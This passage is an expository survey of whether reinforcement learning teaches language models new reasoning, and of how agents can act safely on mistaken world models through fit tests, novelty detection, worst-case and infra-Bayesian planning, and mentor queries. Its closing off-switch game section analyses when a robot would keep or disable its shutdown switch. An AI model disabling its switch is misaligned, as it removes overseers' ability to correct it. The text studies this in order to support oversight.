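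Sutton would go further and have the agent form nearly all of its knowledge while it is running. In 2025 he presented OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that starts with no knowledge specific to its world. The agent would pick out features of its experience, set itself the task of bringing each one about, learn a policy for each task and a model of where that policy leads, and then plan with those models. It would use the results to find new features and repeat the cycle. OaK is still an aim, since Sutton says it needs deep networks that can keep learning reliably for as long as they run and a good method for generating new features, and he doesn't claim to have either.

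## What pretrained language models can still learn from reinforcement learning

A language model starts at the opposite extreme from OaK. After pretraining on text, it already assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This makes a base model's imported prior unusually easy to measure. Researchers can read off the probabilities, or ask the same question a thousand times and count the answers.

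Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models anything new or only makes them more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

### Why an answer must turn up before training can reward it

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program scores each one 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it isn't. The training signal for answer $i$ compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

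$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the signal is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, which could teach it the most.

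If a correct answer has a probability of 0.05, 16 tries will include at least one 56% of the time. If its probability is 0.0001, 64 tries will include one only 0.6% of the time. With 10,000 tries, that rises to 63%, so the model's effective support depends on the number of tries as well as on the model.

The formula for an agent that starts from a default policy implies a similar limit, since a plan with zero default probability stays at zero. But that formula treats every plan separately, while a network uses the same weights for all its answers, so rewards on easy problems can make the model better at hard ones it has never solved. Suppose a solution takes ten correct choices in a row and the model makes each correctly half the time. The model then finds a complete solution once in 1,024 tries on average. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate for each choice to 90%, it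 finds one about 35% of the time.

### Giving the base model more tries

To find out whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model can't, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, gave both models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

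$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A trained model can solve far more problems than its base model when each gets one try per problem, but fewer when each gets many. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while the trained model solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average and the base model solves 2%. With 256 tries, the base model solves about 99% and the trained model 60%.

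Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For maths, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. These models had 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also tested models for coding and for reasoning about pictures. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens to hundreds of tries. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's results over the course of training, on test problems from a collection of competition maths.

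| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

One base model, given enough tries, solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The trained models' answers varied less, but making them more random didn't fully close the gap in problems solved.

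Yue and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained prior, which both makes learning possible and limits it. A model without the prior would almost never write a sensible answer that training could reward, but the prior also leads the model to try almost only what it already favours, and answers that stray from it usually fail. A model that instead learned from a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model however many tries the two were given, because those solutions brought in reasoning from outside its own prior.

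This is good evidence that training of this kind and length mostly raised the success rate on problems the base models could already sometimes solve. The paper's broader claim, that all the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models, has less support. One test of that claim measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, but it covered only two problems. In a listed range of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

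### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find a particular answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. A base model might therefore catch up with a trained one partly by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. In the version published in 2026, Wen and colleagues also claim that training extends what models can solve in coding, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

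Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, they found one for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they used a fairly small model to judge the reasoning, though they checked some of its judgements by hand. Lucky answers probably explain some of the base models' recovery, but it is hard to tell how much.

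Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's answers use valid reasoning, and that valid reasoning leads to the right result 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. By the formula above, answers with valid reasoning get an average signal of +1.46 and those with flawed reasoning get −0.36, so valid reasoning becomes more common. But this works only if the model already reasons validly some of the time. If it never does, training can only reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

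### Which choices training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated which parts of an answer account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model generate the answers, but used the trained model's top-ranked next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, made at about 4% of positions, raised the success rate to 18.4%.

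Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised it to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's preferred token wherever the two models later disagreed gave 14.7%, so most of the further gain came from the trained model's choices.

The base model could evidently produce most of a good solution once something steered it toward one. But 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything after it. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. Within 256 tries it solved 67.5% of the problems, versus 61.4% for the trained model, although it required running both models at every step.

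Some early gains have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a short period of training mostly taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to mark its final answer so that the grading program could find it. Accuracy under a strict grader rose from 5% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Two thousand more training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%. The paper also examined 29 school maths problems that a related model failed before training and solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 tries at each.

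### Longer training, shortcuts and curricula

Longer training may achieve more. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of tries. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so it had a richer prior than pretraining alone would have given it.

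It is hard to show that a method is new to a model when nobody knows exactly what text the model was trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an invented system of symbols. The system's rules might replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so reducing "bae" to "a" takes two steps. The pretraining data contained only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for ending with the right symbol, regardless of the steps it took.

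Answers had a length limit, and the step-by-step solutions to harder problems exceeded it. On the two hardest levels, the base network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries, because it had learned shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and reused them in later problems.

A second method, which trained the network to imitate its own successful answers, did worse. The network copied every step of an answer that reached the right symbol, including invalid steps. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are common in the failures. The shortcuts emerged only if the network had seen consecutive reductions during pretraining, and the same proportion of isolated reductions wasn't enough.

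Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits. The model also used one kind of shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although training had never required it. These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures it almost never used before. But the harder problems were hard because of the length limit, so the models learned shorter ways to do something they might have managed with a higher limit, much like a child who learns to add 2 and 5 by counting up from 5.

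A designer can also supply the first successes. Cai and colleagues gave five models up to 256 tries at each training problem to find those at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve. In each of three rounds, a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the weaker model learned from them before reinforcement learning on problems in a selected range of difficulty. This training raised the share of test problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

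Counting each model's results separately, the base models failed on 538 test problems, and after the curriculum the models could solve 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 problems that their base models could solve. Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. One model that already had training in reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try and only 16.7% within 256 tries. Since a stronger model wrote some of the solutions, the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

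### Combining skills the model already has

A model may have every skill a problem requires and still fail to combine them. In a 2025 paper subtitled *LLMs Learn New Skills in RL by Composing Old Ones*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen in training, including longer ones. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already had the separate skills for that task. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the model's ordinary pretraining may already have taught it something about combining operations.

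Other experiments found less transfer. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first studied some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual sub-problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills until they often solved over 69% of the problems for each skill, but they mostly failed on problems that required both.

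Training on combined problems works better than training on single ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems and were then tested on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% on these chains, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough to learn to combine them.

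What a model can learn from reinforcement learning also depends on how the parts of a solution fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which a model combines several given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped the model with arrangements of calculations it had not seen in training. The model learned balanced arrangements, which split the work between two sub-calculations, earlier than long one-sided chains, some of which remained difficult.

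### Qu's three cases

These results may conflict partly because the models started with different abilities. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring two things before training. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of tries. The second is how well it performs each step when told which one to do, scored by its weakest step.

If a model can do the separate steps of a problem and often solves the whole problem, training can make correct solutions more frequent, which Qu calls amplification. If it can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, the problem is composition-limited, and the model needs combined examples, hints or easier problems. If it also lacks some of the steps, the problem is acquisition-limited, and someone usually has to teach it those steps first. If a model solves problems but fails the tests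 of the separate steps, Qu suspects that the tests are wrong or that the model has found another method.

Qu tested the idea on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. The test problems required two to four operations, including both F and G. The table shows first-try success before and after the same reinforcement learning.

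| What the model studied first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

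In the fourth row, all three models could perform F and G almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. A hundred combined examples were enough for those two to start learning from it. Occasional success at the start was also enough for models to improve. In the third row, training raised success rates from at most 0.5% to between 17% and 40%.

Gemma, in the fourth row, looks like an exception because it solved no test problem in 64 tries but then improved to 48%. Qu later found in its training data that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning. The result fits the theory, but the measurement made in advance had missed these successes.

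The framework explains many of these results. Yue's models could already solve many of their test problems, and training mostly raised their first-try success rates, which is amplification. Yuan's model could already do the separate operations, and training rewarded it for combining them. The failures in *Select and Improve* and *OMEGA*, which Qu doesn't discuss, could also be composition-limited cases, in which complete solutions were too rare for training to reward.

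But it is easy to fit a study into a category once its results are known, especially without fixed thresholds. The second measurement has also not been shown to be useful. Models in the third row scored almost zero on G alone, yet used G correctly inside longer solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing steps separately predicts anything the rate of complete solutions doesn't. The experiments do support the simpler claim that reinforcement learning needs at least a few reachable successes.

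### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with no more than about 32 billion parameters, and often far fewer. Larger base models should solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives training more correct answers to reward. Developers with more computing power can also have the model attempt each problem more times and train it for longer, so that it has time to learn from easier problems how to solve harder ones.

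The type of training may matter too. Most of these models wrote one answer and got one score. Yue and colleagues suggest that an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment, with feedback along the way, might have experiences outside its pretrained prior, as Silver and Sutton hope. But long tasks may require more correct choices before any reward arrives.

Companies seldom release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't repeat Yue's comparison on those systems. A high score from a frontier system doesn't show whether it learned new procedures from rewards, since the score could come partly or wholly from better pretraining or teacher-written solutions.

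Amplification alone can also be very useful. If a base model produces a valid proof once in 1,000 tries, someone who has to check every proof by hand will probably never find one. If training raises the rate to nine in ten, the same person can use the model every day.

### When the context contradicts pretraining

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but a model can also adapt to the text in its context window without changing them. Experimenters can test how well it adapts by giving it examples that contradict what it learned in pretraining, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped.

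In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples they gave to models. They found that small models kept to the labels' usual meanings, while the largest mostly followed the swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, and none learned to use swapped labels correctly from a few examples.

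A low prior alone would not explain this well. If a Bayesian reader gives "the labels are swapped" a prior of one in a million, and each clear example favours it by 10 to 1, six examples would bring it to about even odds. A model that still ignores dozens of clear examples must either be giving them very little weight or be unable to represent the swapped rule. Tests with many more examples could help show which.

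In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Core Francisco Park and colleagues gave common words, such as "apple" and "bird", positions on a hidden grid, and showed a model long sequences of words made by walking from one position to the next. After enough of this text, the model's internal representations of the words came to match the grid. With words that were already related, such as the days of the week, the new structure appeared in the representations, but the familiar one remained dominant.

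### When earlier training makes later learning harder

A network's earlier training can also affect how well it learns, whatever the new evidence. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image-recognition networks on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. The networks had become worse at learning, rather than forgetting what they had learned, because they were always tested on the task they had just studied.

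Over time, many of the networks' units had stopped responding to any input, and the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to new random values. This preserved the networks' ability to learn throughout the series. Random starting weights contain no knowledge of the tasks, but they give a network a variety of units to build on, and ordinary training gradually reduces this variety.

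More pretraining can cause a related problem in language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. They attribute this to weights that had become more sensitive to change, so that the later training did more damage. This is a different cause from the inactive units in Dohare's networks.

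Qu describes a similar finding by Kang and colleagues in 2025 about the supervised training that often comes before reinforcement learning. Versions of a model that scored higher after supervised training sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. Success over many tries predicted the final result much better, so a developer who picks a starting model by its first-try score may pick one with less left to learn from.

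## Designing systems that act on a partly mistaken model

Developers have to deploy agents before anyone has found all the mistakes in the agents' models. Levine imagines a pizza-delivery drone with a harmless goal and a map that labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone puts the pizza down in traffic. Frequent replanning wouldn't prevent this, because every new plan would use the same map. But a designer could have the drone check its map against what it sees, choose a landing spot that would be acceptable even if the map were wrong, or wait for someone to confirm the drop.

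### Testing the favoured hypothesis

The observer that allowed only 0.3 and 0.6 as a coin's chance of heads became almost certain of 0.6, although the coin was fair. A test of fit compares the favoured hypothesis with the data instead of with its rivals. If a coin lands heads $k$ times in $n$ flips and the hypothesis gives heads a probability of $p$, then

$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

is the number of standard deviations between the result and the hypothesis's prediction.

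If 0.6 were right, 100 flips would give 60 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Fifty heads is 2.0 standard deviations below that average, and a result that low would happen about 3% of the time. With 200 heads in 400 flips, the gap is 4.1 standard deviations, and the chance of a result that low is about 1 in 30,000.

The test needs no rival hypothesis, so it suits an agent whose model leaves out the truth. The monopolist, for example, could have used it to reject his wrong demand line. But the test can't help a robot that never pushes the door, because the robot has no data about the door. It can't help the overconfident manager either, because her results match her predictions exactly.

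Stricter tests give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real errors. Suppose the delivery robot checks 50 parts of its model every night. If it raises an alarm whenever a result is more than 2 standard deviations from the prediction, in either direction, it will raise about two false alarms a night even if its model is perfect. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, it will raise about one a year. But at that threshold, the observer would typically need almost 400 flips of the fair coin to reject 0.6, instead of about 100.

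With a fixed threshold, checking after every flip will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. The mathematician Jean Ville found a way to avoid this in 1939. A tester starts with one dollar and bets on each flip at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching $K$ dollars is at most $1/K$, however often the tester checks. A tester who bets against a 0.6 probability of heads, using Laplace's rule to predict each flip, would have 96 cents after 50 heads in 100 flips, about $220 after 200 in 400, and about $29 million after 500 in 1,000.

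A test can also miss an error because it measures the wrong feature. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails passes any fairness test that only counts heads. Counting the switches between heads and tails would reveal the error, since 100 flips of a fair coin should contain about 50 switches and this coin makes 99.

An alarm shows that something is wrong with the model but not what, and the error may not matter. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.59, about 38,000 flips would typically be enough to reject 0.6 at 4 standard deviations, but a bet that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar on heads would still be a good one. So a sensible response depends on what the agent is about to do. The robot could stay on routes where its predictions still hold, drive more slowly elsewhere and report the problem to an engineer. Stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot is in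 front of a fire exit.

### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

A test of fit usually needs many observations, but sometimes an agent must react to the first. A novelty detector checks whether a single observation resembles what the agent has seen before. In the simplest version, the agent calculates the observation's probability under its model and raises an alarm if it is lower than that of, say, 99% of familiar observations.

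An alarm for improbable observations can fail badly, because the most probable observation may be one that almost never occurs. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads. The alarm would never go off for 100 heads in a row, although that run is good evidence that the coin has changed. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar failure in neural networks in 2019. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to the kind it was trained on.

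Geigh Zollicoffer and colleagues, in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2025), use the agent's own predictions instead. Each agent's learned world model predicts the next state, and a mismatch between the predicted and observed states counts as a sign that the world has changed. This suits an agent that acts, because it can detect a change in what its actions do even when everything looks familiar. The method should work less well where the model always predicts badly, such as in a crowded lobby.

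A novelty detector would help the robot that treats a lamp as a camera fault when it appears where the map shows solid wall. The detector can't distinguish a real lamp from a camera fault, but it can send the picture to a person who can. It can't protect the robot from a danger that gives no sign until it is too late.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also allow for errors in its model when it chooses an action. Instead of giving an event a single probability, it can use a set of probabilities, such as all those from 0.3 to 0.7. A common rule is to choose the action with the best worst case across that set.

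Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a small example with two options that each pay one point or nothing. The agent knows only the limits on each option's chance of paying:

| | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Option 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A worst-case planner takes option 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent has to use particular probabilities. If its prior puts option 1 at 0.7 and option 2 at 0.4, it takes option 1 and may average only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also take option 2, so the example shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior. The worst-case planner also keeps taking option 2 even if option 1 has always yielded more. This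 makes sense if an opponent can change the chances at any time, but is wasteful if nobody does.

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a planner that can be anywhere between these extremes. If $\mu(\theta)$ is the agent's probability for model $\theta$, and $U_\theta(a)$ is the value of action $a$ according to that model, the planner scores the action as

$$F(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\, e^{\beta U_\theta(a)}$$

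As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Bayesian average. The more negative $\beta$ is, the more weight the planner gives to models in which the action goes badly. (Positive values make it optimistic, which encourages exploration.)

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a basement passage is clear. Compared with the usual corridor, taking the passage saves ten minutes if it is clear and loses ten if it isn't.

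| $\beta$ | Score of the passage |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 8.0 |
| −0.1 | 5.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Approaching −∞ | −10 |

The robot stops using the passage when $\beta$ falls below about −0.22. The designer has to choose $\beta$ without help from the formula, and the formula only reweights models the agent already has.

Pessimism can also stop an agent from learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a robust planner avoids disasters by staying away from places whose effects it doesn't know. If those places are safe, the planner is in a learning trap, because it can't discover this while it avoids them.

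### Learning with partial descriptions of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, combines worst-case choice with learning. Kosoy explained the motive on the podcast AXRP (2021). A bounded Bayesian agent can use only hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, so it is wrongly certain that the world is equally simple.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses don't have to describe everything. One of Kosoy's examples is the hypothesis that every second digit in an endless string of zeros and ones is zero, while the others could be anything. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can describe the behaviour of objects fairly well with a single probability distribution, but needs a set of distributions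 to describe the behaviour of people.

The agent has a prior over these hypotheses and learns which ones hold. Within each hypothesis, it assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open:

$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the set of distributions that hypothesis $h$ allows after action $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward if the outcome is $y$. Let $V^*$ be the highest $v_h(x)$ of any action $x$ under a true hypothesis $h$. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is $T\,V^*$ minus its total expected reward. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward eventually reaches at least about $V^*$.

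Suppose one of the robot's hypotheses is that the service corridor is clear on at least 80% of days, whatever else happens in the building. If this is true and the robot learns well, it will in the long run find a clear route on at least about 80% of days, even if a caretaker who wants to obstruct it chooses what to block each morning. If the main corridor is also clear on at least 90% of days, and the robot's hypothesis space includes this, the guarantee rises to about 90%. The best true hypothesis in that space sets the guarantee, so the guarantee can be higher in a building where routes are blocked less often.

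This theory deals more directly than the others with a hypothesis space that leaves out the full truth. It still requires at least one of the agent's partial descriptions to be true, but this is a much weaker assumption than having a complete true description. Useful partial descriptions might also be hard to find. A rule that a corridor is usually clear is easy to state, but a rule about how a crowd reacts to an approaching robot may need nearly as much detail as a full model.

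An agent that assumes the worst need not be paralysed by the possibility that a ceiling could collapse, because it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and still averages across them. Suppose it gives 5% probability to a hypothesis on which the ceiling may fall wherever it goes. Every route scores the same under that hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the choice. The possibility of collapse would change the agent's behaviour only if some actions offered an escape. The agent can also learn a hypothesis that puts a low limit on the chance of collapse.

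### Keeping a plan after new evidence

Sets of probabilities cause trouble when an agent updates its beliefs. Suppose the robot considers two descriptions of a building, A and B, and has no basis for assigning a probability to either. Someone on the fifth floor calls for the robot on half of all days under A and on 1% of days under B. Answering a call earns 10 points under A and loses 10 under B, and ignoring it earns nothing. On days without a call, the robot earns nothing under A and 5 points under B.

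| Plan | Average under A | Average under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer calls | 5 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Ignore calls | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |

Before any call comes, the best plan by the robot's own standard is to answer. When a call comes, the obvious method is to update A and B separately and compare the worst cases again. Answering now has a worst case of −10, so the robot abandons its plan and ignores the call.

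The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping two extra numbers for each description: how probable the evidence was under that description, and how much the cases that didn't happen would have added to the agent's average value. After the call, the robot scores an action worth $u$ as $0.5u + 0$ under A and $0.01u + 4.95$ under B. Answering still scores at least 4.85 and ignoring may score 0, so the robot keeps to its plan. This requires the robot to know what it values before the evidence arrives and to keep track of outcomes that never occurred.

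### What learning this way takes

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the idea to bandit problems in which each option has an unknown set of probabilities. Appel and Kosoy later proved limits on regret for a broader class of problems. In one important case, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round is about ten times smaller after a million rounds than after 10,000. Appel and Kosoy don't offer an efficient way to compute the agent's choices.

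Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient method for a special case in which the reward is linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link an action to its average outcome. In a simpler version that learns more slowly, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action, and this region starts out small. If the region contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case in the region, repeats it many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it.

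Because the region is too small at first, the learner tends to overrate actions and so tries them. It may never discover some harmful outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, but only if those outcomes don't occur. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. This is a serious restriction for an agent with limited computation. Worst-case choice also doesn't help an agent that knows enough but stops searching too early, and it gives that agent more to compute.

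### The price of caution

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two options, with a possible trap. One option earns a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. These are the only payoffs in "safe" worlds, but in "risky" worlds the 70% option also sometimes loses 1,000 points. The agents have to learn which option earns points more often, and they don't know which kind of world they are in. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds possible and plans for the worse. In the table, regret is the expected number of points lost compared with the best policy for that world.

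| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent from a very wrong prior when nearly all worlds were risky, but made it give up almost all the advantage of the better option when nearly all were safe. The Bayesian also does better on average when nearly all worlds are safe, since a loss of about 610 points in one run out of a hundred adds only about 6 points to its average regret.

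The reported losses imply that the trap has a 1% chance of going off each time. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knows which option gives the higher reward will avoid the trap if it assigns risky worlds a probability above roughly 4%. A designer who suspects a trap could therefore get much the same protection by raising that probability. Both agents also had risky worlds among their hypotheses from the start, so the experiment tests the effect of a badly wrong prior rather than of a danger missing from the model.

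### Asking a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that combines worst-case planning with human help. The agent ranks its world models by probability and selects them, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across the selected models.

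Suppose a robot has five models of a service lift, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and only the 4% model predicts that the lift will fall under a heavy load. If the robot plans for the most probable models until their combined probability reaches at least 90%, it includes the first three and uses the lift. If the total must reach 98%, it also includes the fourth and stays out.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent hands control to a mentor when its beliefs suggest that the mentor might do better than its own cautious plan. The mentor could be a person or a program already known to be safe. Like the mentor-guided explorer of Cohen, Catt and Hutter, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes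 certain kinds of event that have not happened before.

The second result depends on something like the dogmatic prior, but uses it for a good purpose. An agent that is pessimistic enough gives weight to a model that predicts zero reward after any event that has never occurred before, so it leaves new and possibly irreversible steps to the mentor.

This approach deals with dangers the agent thinks unlikely and with learning traps a mentor knows how to escape. But the proofs assume that one of the agent's models is true and put no limit on how much the agent can compute. The mentor must also be available, perhaps very often at first. Every trip is new in some respect, so a robot cautious about every kind of novelty would presumably ask about everything. And if the mentor once takes a dangerous step without harm, that step is no longer unprecedented.

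### The off-switch game

An agent that asks for help must also accept an answer that goes against its plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the person, but it is unsure of $U$. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

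A person who knows $U$ and chooses correctly will allow the plan only if $U$ is positive. The robot's gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(U, 0)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision is useful to the robot as information about its goal, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

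Suppose the robot wants to clear some boxes out of a corridor. Clearing them is worth 10 points if they are rubbish and −20 if they hold someone's files. The last two columns show the value of waiting for a person who is always right and for one who is wrong 10% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the boxes are rubbish | Clear them now | Wait for a perfect person | Wait for a fallible person |
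|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
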